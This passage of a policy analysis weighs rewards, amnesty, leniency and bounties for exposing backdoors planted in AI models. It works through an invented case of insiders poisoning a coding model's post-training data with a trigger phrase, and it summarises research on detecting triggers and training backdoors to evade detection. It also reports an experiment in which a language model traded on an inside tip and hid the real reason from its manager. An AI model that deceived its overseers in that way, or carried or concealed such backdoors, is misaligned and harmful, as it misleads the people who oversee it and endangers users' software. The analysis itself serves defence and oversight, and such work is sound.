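Rewards for Justice, the programme behind the offer on state hackers, had paid more than $200 million to over 100 people since 1984, according to Intelligence Community News' *State Dept’s RFJ program offers reward for info on malicious cyber actors*. That is an average of roughly $2 million, well below the advertised maximum. The total includes rewards for information on terrorism and other threats to national security, so although it shows that the department pays some of what it promises, it isn't evidence that rewards lead people to expose hackers.

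The condition for payment may matter as much as the amount. A military hacker who never leaves Russia will probably never face an American court, so an informant would have little chance of collecting a reward that required a conviction. A reward for the hacker's name or location can be paid without one.

Neither kind of offer pays for a description of the compromise, which an AI developer would need most. Someone might know a backdoor's trigger without knowing who planted it. The State Department's offer also concerns critical infrastructure, which may not include companies that train AI models. An offer aimed at AI would have to explicitly cover stolen weights and hidden behaviour, and pay for information that lets the developer confirm either one.

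### Cooperation in return for lighter punishment

In a typical American cooperation deal, a defendant pleads guilty, tells investigators what they know and testifies if asked. Prosecutors then recommend a lighter sentence to the judge, who makes the final decision.

These deals appeal mainly to people who have already been caught. Before an arrest, an attacker who confesses accepts a certain loss to avoid a small chance of punishment. After an arrest, the chance of punishment for the crime that police know about is close to 1, and the attacker may have other secrets to trade. An arrest for an ordinary hack could therefore lead the attacker to reveal a backdoor that nobody had suspected.

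The Uber case shows how quickly attackers can break a promise of silence at that point. Both hackers pleaded guilty in October 2019, and one of them testified at Sullivan's trial. They were still awaiting sentence when the jury convicted Sullivan three years later. Whatever caused the delay, a witness awaiting sentence has a strong incentive to keep cooperating.

In July 2022, prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber itself. In return, the company agreed to supply documents, help find witnesses and make its staff available at its own expense. Unlike a company seeking antitrust leniency, Uber was not racing another conspirator to confess. Prosecutors gave weight to the new management's decision to disclose the breach and to the help Uber had already given them.

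To get its deal with prosecutors, Uber admitted the facts in writing and agreed never to dispute them if the deal broke down. Prosecutors decide whether Uber has broken the deal, and need only find that a breach is more likely than not. But they must give Uber notice, wait 30 days for a reply and allow an appeal to a more senior official. The promise not to prosecute binds only one federal prosecutor's office, so other agencies, the states and foreign governments can still act.

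A large company with good lawyers can tolerate those risks, but a lone hacker might reasonably fear that confessing in San Francisco would lead to charges in New York or Berlin. A deal for someone who had compromised a frontier model would be more attractive if it bound every federal prosecutor and, where possible, the authorities in the other countries affected.

Prosecutors also have leverage over a dishonest seller that a company paying hush money lacks, because they can require the attacker to reveal every trigger and cancel the deal if a concealed one is found. This threat works only if someone could find the concealed trigger, and the audits described earlier make that doubtful. When weights have been stolen, a cooperating attacker can say who received copies but cannot get them back.

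### Informants in other countries

Hackers who are state officers are harder to arrest than ordinary criminals, whom police can catch when they travel to a country willing to hand them over. State officers act on orders, and their government protects them and can tell them to stay at home. By 2021 the United States had charged 12 Russians over election hacking and six Russian military officers over attacks that included NotPetya, and none had been handed over for trial, according to Dark Reading's *State Dept. to Pay Up to $10M for Information on Foreign Cyberattacks*. Russia also shelters some criminal hackers, who can be hard to arrest for the same reason.

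For such an officer, the American penalty for silence, pS, is close to zero, so an offer to waive it is worth almost nothing. An officer who confesses has to fear punishment by their own government, which may treat the confession as treason. The US government cannot waive that punishment and can only help the officer and their family escape.

The State Department accepts tips through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and may pay in cryptocurrency or relocate a source. The U.S. Department of Justice also mentioned possible relocation in a more recent case against Russians accused of running infrastructure for cybercriminals. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for AI whistleblowers who face threats of violence. At least four of the 30 people in their study faced such threats. They also suggest S visas, which let foreign informants stay in the United States, for people who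 report violations abroad.

Relocation can be worth more than a bigger reward. Suppose an officer would lose $2 million in income and property by fleeing. The officer also believes there is a 40% chance that the home government will take revenge on the family, a harm the officer considers as bad as losing $20 million. The expected cost of speaking is then $10 million ($2 million plus 40% of $20 million), so a guaranteed $10 million reward would only offset it, leaving conscience aside.

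| Offer | Expected cost of speaking | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, no relocation | $10 million | More than 100% |
| $20 million, no relocation | $10 million | More than 50% |
| $10 million, with relocation that cuts the risk to 10% | $4 million | More than 40% |

The last column is the hardest to influence. Once an informant has handed over a name, the government could pay less than the informant hoped, or nothing. An offer of "up to $10 million" guarantees no minimum. A suspicious informant can also point to cases in which the US government withdrew a promise. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, cancelled plea deals that three men accused over the September 11 attacks had already signed, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, according to Law360's *Justices Reject 9/11 Plea Deals*. Those cases have little in common with a hacker's, but a careful lawyer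 would mention them.

A guaranteed minimum payment would help, as would moving the informant's family first and leaving the money with a neutral third party. Exchanging information for money in stages would protect both sides. An informant who knew a backdoor's trigger could give it to an independent laboratory, which would tell the government only whether the trigger made the model misbehave. If it did, the government would release part of the payment, and then the rest when it received the trigger.

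An insider whom a foreign state has placed in an AI company needs a different offer. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, consider insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, to be potentially the most harmful kind. Local police can arrest such an insider, so leniency is valuable to them, but they may also have relatives in the country that sent them. An offer of a lighter sentence would probably fail if it did not also cover those relatives.

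### Informants under international AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would each be tempted to cheat, since a country could benefit from its rivals' restraint while continuing its own work in secret. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower programme could discourage cheating by making discovery more likely.

The whistleblowers' cases give some reason for hope. Intelligence was the most common field, at 20% of the sample, so people do sometimes expose secretive state organisations. At least two-thirds of all the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But 73% of the cases took place in the United States, and an engineer in an authoritarian country may face far worse than dismissal.

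A programme of this kind would be more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person who knew about a secret project had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 such people would have a 92% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 50 would have a 22% chance. A government planning to cheat would therefore keep the group small and loyal, as would a ring of saboteurs.

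Penalties could not fund these rewards the way they fund the SEC's, because a government that breaks an agreement may refuse to pay. The other members would have to pay into a fund in advance, and at least some would have to promise visas and protection, because the informant could not safely stay at home. The accused government would call this espionage, and some governments might refuse to join an agreement that invited their own citizens to inform on them.

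False informants would be a bigger problem than in finance. A rival might send someone with an invented story to trigger an inspection of a sensitive laboratory or to waste the inspectors' time. Inspectors could first check the claims that can be tested from outside, such as the location of an undeclared data centre or its power supply, and demand entry only if those held up. This would work less well for a secret change to a model trained in a declared data centre, because the building and its electricity use would look normal.

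### Offers to AI models

An AI model may hold the only evidence of its own hidden aims, so a developer might offer it something in return for revealing them. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model traded shares on an inside tip, despite management's disapproval, and consistently left the real reason out of its reports to its manager. Researchers could repeat the test, making an offer in half of the runs, such as a promise that a person would review the model's objections before any retraining, and compare how often the model disclosed the real reason. They would also need to make the offer to models with no hidden aim, to see how many confessed falsely. Martin and Mercer caution that such behaviour need not be intended to deceive, so a rise in confessions might reflect the wording of the offer more than its value to the model. The developer would still have to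 keep its promises, because later models may learn from published accounts of how it treated earlier ones.

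## One hidden backdoor, tested against every mechanism

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency pays an engineer at an American AI company to plant a backdoor in its coding model. The company requires two people to approve any change to its training data, so the engineer brings in an accomplice who reviews datasets. Together they add 1,000 examples that teach the model to weaken login checks whenever a software project contains a certain phrase. The company releases the model, and thousands of businesses start writing software with it.

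This case is invented, but the method is plausible. The two work on post-training data, the examples a company uses to refine a model after it has learned from general text. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, but that an insider can study the filters and write examples that get past them. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the internet. A thousand examples might be enough, since Lamerton and Roger needed fewer to teach a model a fixed-trigger backdoor that worked almost every time, though their models were far smaller than frontier models.

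### What each witness would do

A colleague notices that the 1,000 examples have no record of where they came from. California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking, so it might not protect a report of missing records, which could be the result of careless work. The company has little reason to retaliate, since it is the victim. Nobody offers a reward, because the company has broken no law and there is no fine to share.

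The disclosure condition therefore reduces to M > C, and the colleague probably meets it. If a false accusation would cost the colleague $20,000 in damaged relationships, and the suspicion is 50% likely to be wrong, a clear conscience only has to be worth more than $10,000 to them.

The colleague risks much more if their manager is part of the plot or simply trusts the engineer. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported to someone inside the organisation, while more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. A colleague who starts with such a manager could lose a well-paid job and alert the engineer. A direct line to the security team would reduce that risk.

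The security chief learns of the missing records and suspects sabotage. The company could retrain the model and tell nobody. California law would not require the company to report the backdoor until it had injured or killed someone, though the European code's five-day reporting deadline might apply.

If disclosure would cost the company $20 million, as in the earlier example of an escaped model, the condition is not met at a 5% chance of discovery. Waiving fines would not help, because the company does not expect to be fined, so the legal penalty for concealment would have to exceed $380 million. If the chief learned that outsiders also knew, and put the chance of discovery at 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough.

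The chief may be at greater risk than the company. A chief who hid the backdoor while the company was answering the FTC's questions about security incidents could face a conviction like that of Uber's Joseph Sullivan.

An outside tester reviewing a bank's software sees that the model wrote a weak login check in one project and sound ones everywhere else, but doesn't know which phrase caused the weak one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about even the much more familiar problem of jailbreaks.

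A bounty might cover the finding, depending on who built the model. OpenAI's safety bounty could pay up to $7,500, while Anthropic's biology bounty would pay nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), in July 2025 Google's programme accepted reports about model manipulation, and Meta's covered only privacy and security issues.

A tester with a 10% chance of winning $7,500 has an expected payout of $750. If publishing the strange result would bring $20,000 worth of reputation, the tester will tell the public instead of the company, and the foreign agency will find out too. An independent bounty for unexplained model behaviour might attract such reports privately, but it would also receive many reports of ordinary bugs. Rethink Priorities estimated that trying out a new safety bounty could cost $50,000 to $500,000.

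Finally, an allied government learns of the backdoor from a source inside the foreign agency. Telling Washington could expose the source, and by staying silent, the ally can keep watching the agency. If the ally's own ministries use the model, it can protect them by quietly switching to another. The ally is therefore unlikely to meet the disclosure condition unless it trusts the Americans to hide where the tip came from. It could insist on secrecy under the American process for reviewing software flaws, which makes it more willing to tell Washington, but the developer may then never learn of the backdoor.

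### The accomplice's price

The accomplice knows both the trigger and who planted it. Silence is worth $1 million to the accomplice, because the agency has promised to pay that much in instalments while the backdoor stays secret. Punishment would be as bad as losing $10 million, and confessing would cost $1 million in legal fees and lost work. The accomplice expects a 50% chance of collecting any reward, would get no moral satisfaction from confessing, and would face no penalty after a full amnesty. These figures are illustrative.

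If the chance of discovery is 5%, silence is worth $500,000, which is $1 million minus an expected penalty of $500,000. Confessing under an amnesty is worth half the reward minus $1 million, so the reward must exceed $3 million for confession to be worth more than silence. At a 20% chance of discovery, silence and an unrewarded confession under the amnesty both cost $1 million, so the accomplice breaks even between them without a reward.

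The table shows the reward that must be exceeded under other assumptions.

| Chance of discovery | Full amnesty, 50% chance of payment | Full amnesty, 25% chance of payment | Half the penalty waived, 50% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4 million | $8 million | $14 million |
| 5% | $3 million | $6 million | $13 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| 20% | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

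Amnesty matters more than money here. Without any amnesty, and with a 5% chance of discovery, the reward would have to exceed $23 million. Once the agency has paid half the instalments, the accomplice has only $500,000 left to lose, so a reward above $2 million would be enough. If the accomplice feared the agency's revenge and put the cost of speaking at $3 million, the reward would have to exceed $7 million.

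An incomplete amnesty has a similar effect. The accomplice may have broken laws on espionage, computer crime and tax, which different authorities enforce. If $2 million worth of punishment remained, the reward would again have to exceed $7 million. For corruption cases that involve several offences, FREE Policy Briefs (2016) suggests a single office where people can report all their crimes and receive leniency for them together. Prosecutors would have to give up some independence to make that work.

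No American programme now offers the accomplice a standing amnesty with a reward. A lawyer could try to negotiate a deal with prosecutors, but the accomplice could not know the terms in advance. The engineer is even less likely to come forward, because leniency programmes usually exclude the person who started the plot.

The colleague's report could change the accomplice's mind. If it raised the accomplice's estimate of the chance of discovery from 5% to 30%, silence would cost $2 million on average, and amnesty alone would be enough. A strict rule that officials must not already know of the crime might then exclude the accomplice. It would be better to keep the amnesty open until investigators had found the trigger or identified the people who planted it. The drawback is that some people would confess only when they expected to be caught.

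### The mechanisms compared

The evidence ratings below concern each mechanism in its original field, since none has a record of exposing backdoors in AI models.

| Mechanism | Person reached | Term changed | Strength of evidence | Main failure in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Colleague | Lowers C | Moderate that retaliation is common, weak that laws prevent it | Odd records may not amount to a reportable violation |
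| Cash rewards | Colleague, sometimes the accomplice | Raises R and q | Moderate, from fraud cases and experiments | The developer is a victim, so there may be no fine to share |
| Leniency | Accomplice | Lowers s | Moderate for confessions, disputed for deterrence | It has little value when discovery is unlikely |
| Penalty-free reports | Security chief | Lowers s | Strong that people report, weak on accidents prevented | Lawsuits and lost customers remain |
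| Software bug bounties | Outside tester | Raises R | Fairly strong for valuable software flaws | False reports can overwhelm reviewers |
| AI safeguard bounties | Outside tester | Raises R | Moderate for jailbreaks | Most do not clearly cover backdoors |
| Government review of flaws | Officials who receive the ally's tip | Adds harm to the public, which the condition omits | Weak, with one year of published counts | The ally can demand secrecy |
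| Rewards and deals for naming attackers | The attackers' acquaintances, or the engineer after arrest | Raises R or lowers s | Weak, with few documented successes | A name does not reveal the trigger |

The colleague is the easiest person to reach but has the weakest evidence. Most of the problems below come from reaching the accomplice, who has the best evidence.

### Checking a trigger that only the informant knows

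A reported trigger is quick to test, and even one word of it may be enough for an auditor to guess the rest, as Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. However, a phrase that makes a model misbehave does not prove that anyone planted it, because models have accidental weaknesses and a dishonest informant could search for a phrase that exposes one. A model that nobody has tampered with can also appear compromised when the tester knows what to look for. Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor full details of the secret loyalty they had planted. Their smallest model showed the loyalty in 40% of 20 conversations, but the original, unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

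A laboratory therefore needs something to compare the results with. It could test the informant's phrase and several similar ones on both the released model and a copy saved before training on the suspicious examples. If only the released model writes weak login checks, and only after the informant's phrase, the examples are very likely the cause. This comparison requires developers to keep old copies and let outsiders test them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that recording every step of training would probably create major storage bottlenecks, but saving a copy before each new batch of post-training data should take much less storage.

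The accomplice may remember only part of the phrase. That could still help, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor. The technique in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "deploy" for a model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT". None of those phrases activated the backdoor, but someone who partly remembers the trigger might recognise which one resembled it.

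A careful attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the backdoor's trigger. When Lamerton and Roger included such examples in training, their mid-sized model behaved normally in 98.5% of conversations without the trigger, compared with 78% when they left the examples out. A laboratory that tries an informant's half-remembered phrase and sees nothing unusual therefore cannot conclude that the informant is lying.

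Investigators can also search for the trigger themselves. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But the clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

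Khilar's method compares a model's weights with those of the model it was built from, without running the suspect model. It identified a word or fragment of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. But when Khilar trained models to evade detection, the method recovered none of their triggers, and the backdoors still worked perfectly.

The hardest cases may have no technical fix. Khilar cites mathematical results showing that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test in some kinds of neural network. The engineer in this example can only poison the training data, and it is disputed whether that kind of attacker can do the same. Informants are most valuable where detection tools fail, but investigators also have the least independent evidence there to disprove a false claim.

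### People who plant flaws to collect rewards

Planting a backdoor and then reporting it for a reward is profitable only if the chance of being traced is low enough. Suppose the reward is $4 million with a 50% chance of payment, and if investigators trace the backdoor to the person who planted it, they refuse the reward and impose a penalty equivalent to $10 million. Ignoring whatever else the person loses by speaking, the fraud is profitable if the chance of being traced is below about 17%. Doubling the reward raises that threshold to 29%.

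Amnesty would make the fraud safer if the same confession could earn both a pardon and a reward. To prevent this, a programme could offer amnesty to the person who started a plot but pay rewards only to others. Two people could still commit the fraud together, with the engineer planting the backdoor and the accomplice reporting it. A $4 million reward would not cover the engineer's $10 million penalty, so the pair would lose money. A $13 million reward, the amount needed if the amnesty waived only half the penalty, could leave both of them better off.

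The programme could also hold back part of the reward until investigators had established who planted the backdoor, but honest informants would then have to wait for full payment. If the delay lowered an accomplice's estimate of q from 50% to 40%, the reward needed at a 5% chance of discovery would rise from $3 million to $3.75 million.

Better records would make tracing easier. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping logs that nobody can alter and having several people approve changes to training data. In this case the second approval failed because the engineer chose the reviewer. If the company had picked one of 20 reviewers at random, the engineer would have had a 5% chance of getting the accomplice. Reviewers picked at random would know less about the work, though, and would slow it down.

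### Insiders who steal reports

In 2022, an employee of the bounty platform HackerOne stole researchers' bug reports and sent them to the affected companies to claim the rewards. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack (2022). Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) quotes HackerOne as saying the employee collected bounties "in a handful of disclosures".

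HackerOne learned of the thefts because one customer doubted that two people had found the same flaw independently. Such coincidences are common, so the thief could plausibly claim to have found the flaws independently. HackerOne identified the likely culprit within 11 hours of the customer explaining its suspicions. According to Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022), the company credited its access logs and said it would hire more staff to watch for insider threats and build tools to detect unusual access.

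An official who received the accomplice's confession could steal it in the same way, by giving the trigger to a friend who would claim the reward. The accomplice's lawyer could guard against this by first sending a neutral party a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that doesn't reveal the report but can later prove what it contained. This would cost little and settle who reported first, but it would not stop the official from selling the trigger to the foreign agency.

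The office would need access logs and alerts to catch that kind of leak, and someone to review them. It could not simply keep its staff away from the reports. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice said the stolen data had been central to the employee's daily work.

### How amnesty can encourage the first offence

Someone who can confess later without punishment has less reason to avoid the crime. Evidence for this comes from tax evasion, where many governments reduce fines for people who declare hidden accounts.

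Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, studied an American programme that began in 2009 and drew about 15,000 taxpayers. She compared American deposits in offshore banking centres with a weighted mix of deposits from Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden. The two had followed a similar path before the programme, but American deposits fell less afterwards, and she concludes that the programme increased evasion. The evidence is suggestive, because deposits are an imperfect measure of evasion and the financial crisis was also moving money at the time.

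In Langenmayr's model, the programme leads people with a moderately strong conscience to evade taxes they would otherwise pay, because they can confess if the chance of detection rises. Governments can still gain, because a confession saves investigators work. About 60% of respondents to her survey of German tax authorities said that a voluntary disclosure greatly reduced the effort needed to assess a case.

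The same trade-off applies to backdoors. If amnesty led to 20% more plots, it would have to expose more than one plot in six to leave fewer hidden. That seems achievable if many plots involve several people, but nobody has data on how many more plots amnesty would cause or what share it would expose.

A government could avoid encouraging new plots by offering amnesty without warning and only for past acts. *Coming Clean on Your Taxes* finds that generous terms are likely to be optimal when taxpayers don't expect them, but that people who do expect them may start evading taxes. It is hard to convince people that the offer won't be repeated. The United States, for example, followed its 2009 tax programme with another in 2011 and an open-ended one in 2012.

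Another option is to make the terms stricter over time. The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015) advises governments to consider raising the fine for people who disclose when they expect detection to improve. That would be premature for backdoors, because if half the penalty remained after confession, the accomplice would confess without a reward only when the chance of discovery exceeded 70%.

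Amnesty can also help criminals trust each other. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) notes that criminals cannot sue a partner who breaks a deal, so whoever acts first risks being cheated. The accomplice takes this risk by approving the poisoned data before being paid. Without amnesty, the accomplice's threat to confess if the agency stops paying is not credible, because confessing would bring a $10 million penalty. Amnesty can make the threat credible, which gives the agency a reason to keep paying and the accomplice less reason to fear joining the plot.

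The size of the reward determines whether this happens. At a 5% chance of discovery, a cheated accomplice would confess for any reward above $1 million, whereas one who still expected the full $1 million from the agency would need more than $3 million. A $2 million reward would therefore persuade only a cheated accomplice to confess, which would help enforce the criminals' bargain without exposing it.

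Buccirossi and Spagnolo propose either leaving a confessor with at least the penalty they could expect from staying silent, or paying a reward larger than the gain from the crime. A small penalty would discourage some confessions, and a large reward would cost more and attract more false claims. Their result comes from a mathematical model, so it shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

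### Reports that warn the attacker

The engineer may notice the security team asking about the 1,000 examples and delete evidence, and the agency could then use the backdoor before the company closes it. Investigators should first copy the logs and training files to storage that the engineer cannot reach, and tell as few people as possible.

Investigating quietly leaves customers exposed. If the agency had a 1% chance each day of using the backdoor to cause $50 million of damage, the expected damage over a 30-day investigation would be about $13 million. The company could instead return customers to an earlier version of the model and blame a technical fault. Customers would lose some features, and the agency might guess the real reason.

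The company could also keep the model running and have a second AI system look for weak logins in the code the model writes, but the engineer might have compromised that system too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the kind of classifier developers use as a safeguard. A checker from another developer would be safer, but customers would have to let a second company see their code.

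The company does not control when the outside tester publishes, but it could pay for a short delay and promise to allow publication afterwards. In this example, the payment would have to cover whatever part of the $20,000 in reputation the tester would lose by waiting. The company would also have to admit that the finding was important, which might make the tester more eager to publish.

### Secrets that the receiving office must protect

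An office that accepted all these reports would hold the informants' names and a working trigger. A foreign agency would want both, and a criminal who stole the trigger could use it against any customer who still had the compromised model. Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, and strong cybersecurity to protect informants' identities.

The office could store names separately from technical evidence and require two officials to approve access to a trigger. But this separation makes related reports harder to connect. The colleague's missing records and the tester's weak login check are each easy to dismiss, but together they point to a particular batch of data. So a few analysts would need to see the technical part of every report about the same model, with the names removed.

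Removing names may not be enough to protect the informant when only two or three people could have known a fact. Before questioning anyone at the company, the office would have to work out which details could identify the informant. It might need a cover story, such as the routine audit suggested earlier, which would cause the same delay for customers.
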